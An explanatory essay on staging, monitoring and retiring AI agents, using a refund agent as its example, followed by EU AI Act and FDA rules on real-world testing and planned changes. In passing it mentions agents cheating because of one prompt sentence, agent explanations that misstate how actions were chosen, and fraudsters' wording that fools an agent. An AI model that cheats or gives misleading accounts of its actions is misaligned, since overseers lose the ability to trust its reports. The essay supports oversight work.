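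In the next 2,000 cases the agent drafts a decision and a clerk approves or changes it. A high approval rate is little evidence that clerks are catching errors, because if 2% of drafts are wrong, a clerk who catches every error still approves 98%, while one who approves everything approves 100%. So the shop plants 50 wrong drafts, which the payment system will not pay, and requires the clerks to catch at least 40. If they catch 40, about eight of the agent's own 40 errors would get through. If they catch only 20, about 24 would get through, and the shop would have to improve the review before continuing. Planted errors should resemble real ones, or the clerks may learn to spot them.

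The agent then handles a random 5% of requests (200 a week) alone for eight weeks. It can pay at most $100 per refund and $2,500 a day, and passes larger requests to a clerk. The payment system enforces these limits, because an agent can ignore a written instruction. Clerks audit every decision the next day, so a fault they catch in the first audit costs at most about $5,000.

The shop stops the agent after any serious error, or after ten ordinary errors in a week. At an error rate of 2%, it expects four ordinary errors a week, and the chance of ten or more is a little under 1%. Over eight weeks, the chance of a false stop is about 6%. If the error rate rises to 6%, the weekly chance of a stop is about 76%. Lonkar warns against checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly. If the shop tested at the usual 5% significance level each week, it would have about a 34% chance of at least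 one false stop in eight weeks.

To pass the last gate, the agent must also do as well as the clerks on complaints, waiting times and the cost of fraud, for requests of up to $100. The shop then raises the agent's share of requests to 25% before raising it to 100%, because some risks grow as the agent handles more requests. A fraudster who finds wording that fools the agent has only a one-in-20 chance of reaching it during the 5% stage. Once the agent handles every request, the same trick works every time, and other people may copy it.

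### What to monitor

An agent can reach the right result despite making mistakes along the way. The refund agent, for example, might pay the right amount after opening the wrong customer's file. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the agent's "trajectory", the full record of its reasoning, actions and results, with alerts for unusual sequences or repeated failures. They cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8% of tests covered matters such as security, speed and privacy. An AI grader can read far more trajectories than people can, but Reid and colleagues recommend rechecking it against human readers whenever the grader or the agents change. They also warn that an agent's explanation of an action may not reflect how it chose that action.

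The shop can measure the clerks' review time, the share of planted errors they catch and how well they decide cases without the agent. A fall in review time might mean that the drafts have improved or that the clerks have stopped reading them, so the shop needs the planted errors to tell which. It should also ask the clerks what extra work the agent creates, since nobody may have thought to count it.

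The shop also has to measure its overall results, such as total refunds as a share of sales, fraud, customers who come back and the time from request to payment. It needs these figures from before it introduced the agent, and from a comparison group for as long as it keeps one. If the agent passes all the difficult cases to the same two clerks, customers can wait longer even as the agent gets faster.

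Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody chose to measure. Huo and colleagues suggest linking each user's report to the record of what the agent did, and ranking reports by frequency and effect on the business. Severity should sometimes override frequency, because one payment to a stolen account deserves attention before 50 complaints about tone. Reports are also one-sided, because customers who are wrongly refused a refund will complain but most who get too much won't. The shop therefore has to keep auditing a random sample of decisions even if complaints fall to zero.

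### New versions and retirement

An agent in full use will keep changing. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, a guide for its cloud customers, sorts changes into three levels of risk. Minor changes to prompt wording need only automated tests. New tool connections and changes to a prompt's structure also need review by a colleague. A new model, more autonomy, new kinds of tool or changes to safeguards need approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner. Automated tests run before any human review. The guide also recommends rolling back automatically when quality falls below a threshold and testing the rollback procedure every quarter.

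It makes sense to review riskier changes more closely, because people tend to bypass a slow procedure when every small correction has to go through it. But it is hard to know in advance which changes are minor. Reid and colleagues argue that an agent with a reworded prompt is effectively a different agent, and one sentence in the instructions caused much of the cheating in Vaid's teams. The automated tests for the lowest level therefore have to include the whole group of agents and some of the situations most likely to cause problems.

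Small losses can also add up. If every update may be one point worse than the version before it, 20 updates can pass and leave the agent 20 points worse. Lonkar avoids this by comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version. If the organisation later replaces the reference, it has to test the new one against the old, and the permitted losses add up:

$$\text{largest total loss} = \epsilon + \rho_1 + \rho_2 + \dots + \rho_K$$

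Here ε is the loss allowed against the current reference, and each ρ is the loss allowed at one replacement. If ε and each ρ are two points, then after five replacements the agent could be 12 points below the original, but the organisation would know that limit.

Retiring an AI system gets much less attention. The August checklist ends with continued improvement, and Lonkar's scheme ends with commitment. When the shop retires its refund agent, it has to cancel the agent's passwords, reassign open cases and keep the records in case customers dispute a decision. It should also remove any notes that other agents might still follow. Above all, it needs enough people who can still do the work, which is difficult if the clerks who used to do it left two years ago.

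### Where staging can mislead

A pilot can succeed because people supervise it closely. Reid and colleagues note that this closer involvement may hide coordination problems that appear when people step back. In the refund example, clerks who catch 80% of errors reduce the rate that customers experience from 2% to 0.4%. When the clerks stop approving cases, customers get five times as many errors from the same agent. Clerks may also finish incomplete cases or correct an address without reporting it. The shop should count errors before the clerks correct them, and remove supervision from a random share of cases while clerks still supervise the rest, so that it can compare the two groups.

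The daily audit is unusually close supervision. Auditing all 4,000 decisions a week in full use would cost too much, but auditing a random 200 would detect a rise in the error rate about as well as the full audit did during the 5% stage. It would not limit the damage as well, because a 6% error rate means 12 errors a week at the 5% stage and 240 in full use.

Another problem is that the agent may change during the trial. Lonkar does not let a candidate change itself during the canary, because the organisation would then be monitoring a different system from the one that passed the audit. Huo and colleagues advise organisations to keep adding lessons to the agent's prompt, memory or tools once it is in use, but they also ask who would audit such changes. An organisation can follow both recommendations by collecting the lessons, adding them in batches and treating the updated agent as a new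 candidate each time. A refund agent that changed every week would complete at most 200 live cases per version. The shop also needs its supplier to keep the model fixed during the trial, or at least to announce changes.

Rollback can also fail: in Qin and colleagues' simulation, it worked in 79.8% of the cases where a version's behaviour drifted after activation. Even a successful rollback restores only the software. The shop can find and pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, but it probably won't recover money from a fraudster or win back everyone who has gone to a competitor. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before the agent gets access to them and planning how to compensate for any other actions.

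Staging also delays the benefits of a good agent. If the refund agent saves $3 a request, full use saves $12,000 a week, and the shop forgoes up to about $190,000 during the 16 weeks of trials. Suppose a bad fault would cost $1 million if the agent skipped the trials, and that the trials would catch it. The trials are then worth their cost only if the chance of such a fault is above about 19%. The shop could shorten the trials for a more trustworthy agent. Running the silent trial on every request would cut it from four weeks to half a week, although it might miss problems that occur only at the end of the month.

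Delaying rollout is more serious when the agent prevents injuries. If Waymo's estimates are right, there are about 20 more crashes with a serious injury or death for every 100 million miles that people drive instead of its cars. This is a reason to make stages short and informative, and to expand quickly once the evidence is good. It is a weaker reason to skip stages, because nobody knows whether the agent prevents injuries until someone has tested it.

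### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of these steps compulsory for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its staged rollout would be voluntary. The agent would still have to tell customers that it is an AI system, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

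Article 60 of the Act covers trials in real conditions before a high-risk system goes on sale. The provider needs a testing plan and, in general, approval from the national authority, though no reply within 30 days can count as approval. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw. Qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. A trial may last up to six months and may be extended once by up to six more. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the trial.

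These conditions protect participants but limit what a trial can find. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. A pilot with 200 cases a week would cover about 5,200 in six months. If it had no serious failures, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about one in 1,700, by the rule of three.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, widened the scope of Article 60, which covers real-world testing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article previously covered only systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. It now also covers AI in products such as medical devices. For vehicles, aircraft and machinery, a new Article 60a lets each country set up its own framework for trials. These frameworks must adopt most of Article 60's conditions but not the one on reversible decisions, presumably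 because a moving vehicle's actions can't be undone. The new provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they go on sale. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and, where relevant, study how it interacts with other AI systems. They need a written monitoring plan, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they no longer have to follow a European Commission template. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days, and within 10 if somebody has died. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will mostly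 report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

The dates are less simple than the widespread talk of a postponement suggests:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Rules on real-world testing apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit |
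| 2 August 2028 | Main duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, but its monitoring duty probably has little practical effect yet because the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, and notes that the new dates are fixed.

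Except for systems intended for public authorities, those already on the market when the main duties begin come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. This spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but gives them a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements. A recruitment system whose design stayed much the same could run for years without the monitoring the Act requires of newer ones.

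### Planned changes to medical AI in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works poorly for AI models that improve with regular retraining. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

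FDA guidance asks a company to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a sepsis alarm might plan to retrain it on each hospital's records, and promise to release a new version only if it catches at least 80% of cases with no increase in false alarms. Using the alarm to predict heart attacks would be a new purpose and would need a new application to the FDA.

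As in Lonkar's audit, the company commits to the tests and limits before it knows how the new version will perform. This also saves the FDA from reviewing dozens of similar updates. But the FDA has to judge a method for producing versions that don't exist yet, so the plan has to be more specific than a promise to maintain "good performance", which would let almost any update through.

Under separate rules for incidents, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and hospitals have 10 working days to report a death. Staff may not recognise that an alarm contributed to a death if the patient was already very ill and the alarm stayed silent. A change plan covers only changes to the device, but the hospital can change too, as hospitals with sepsis alarms found when the pandemic began.
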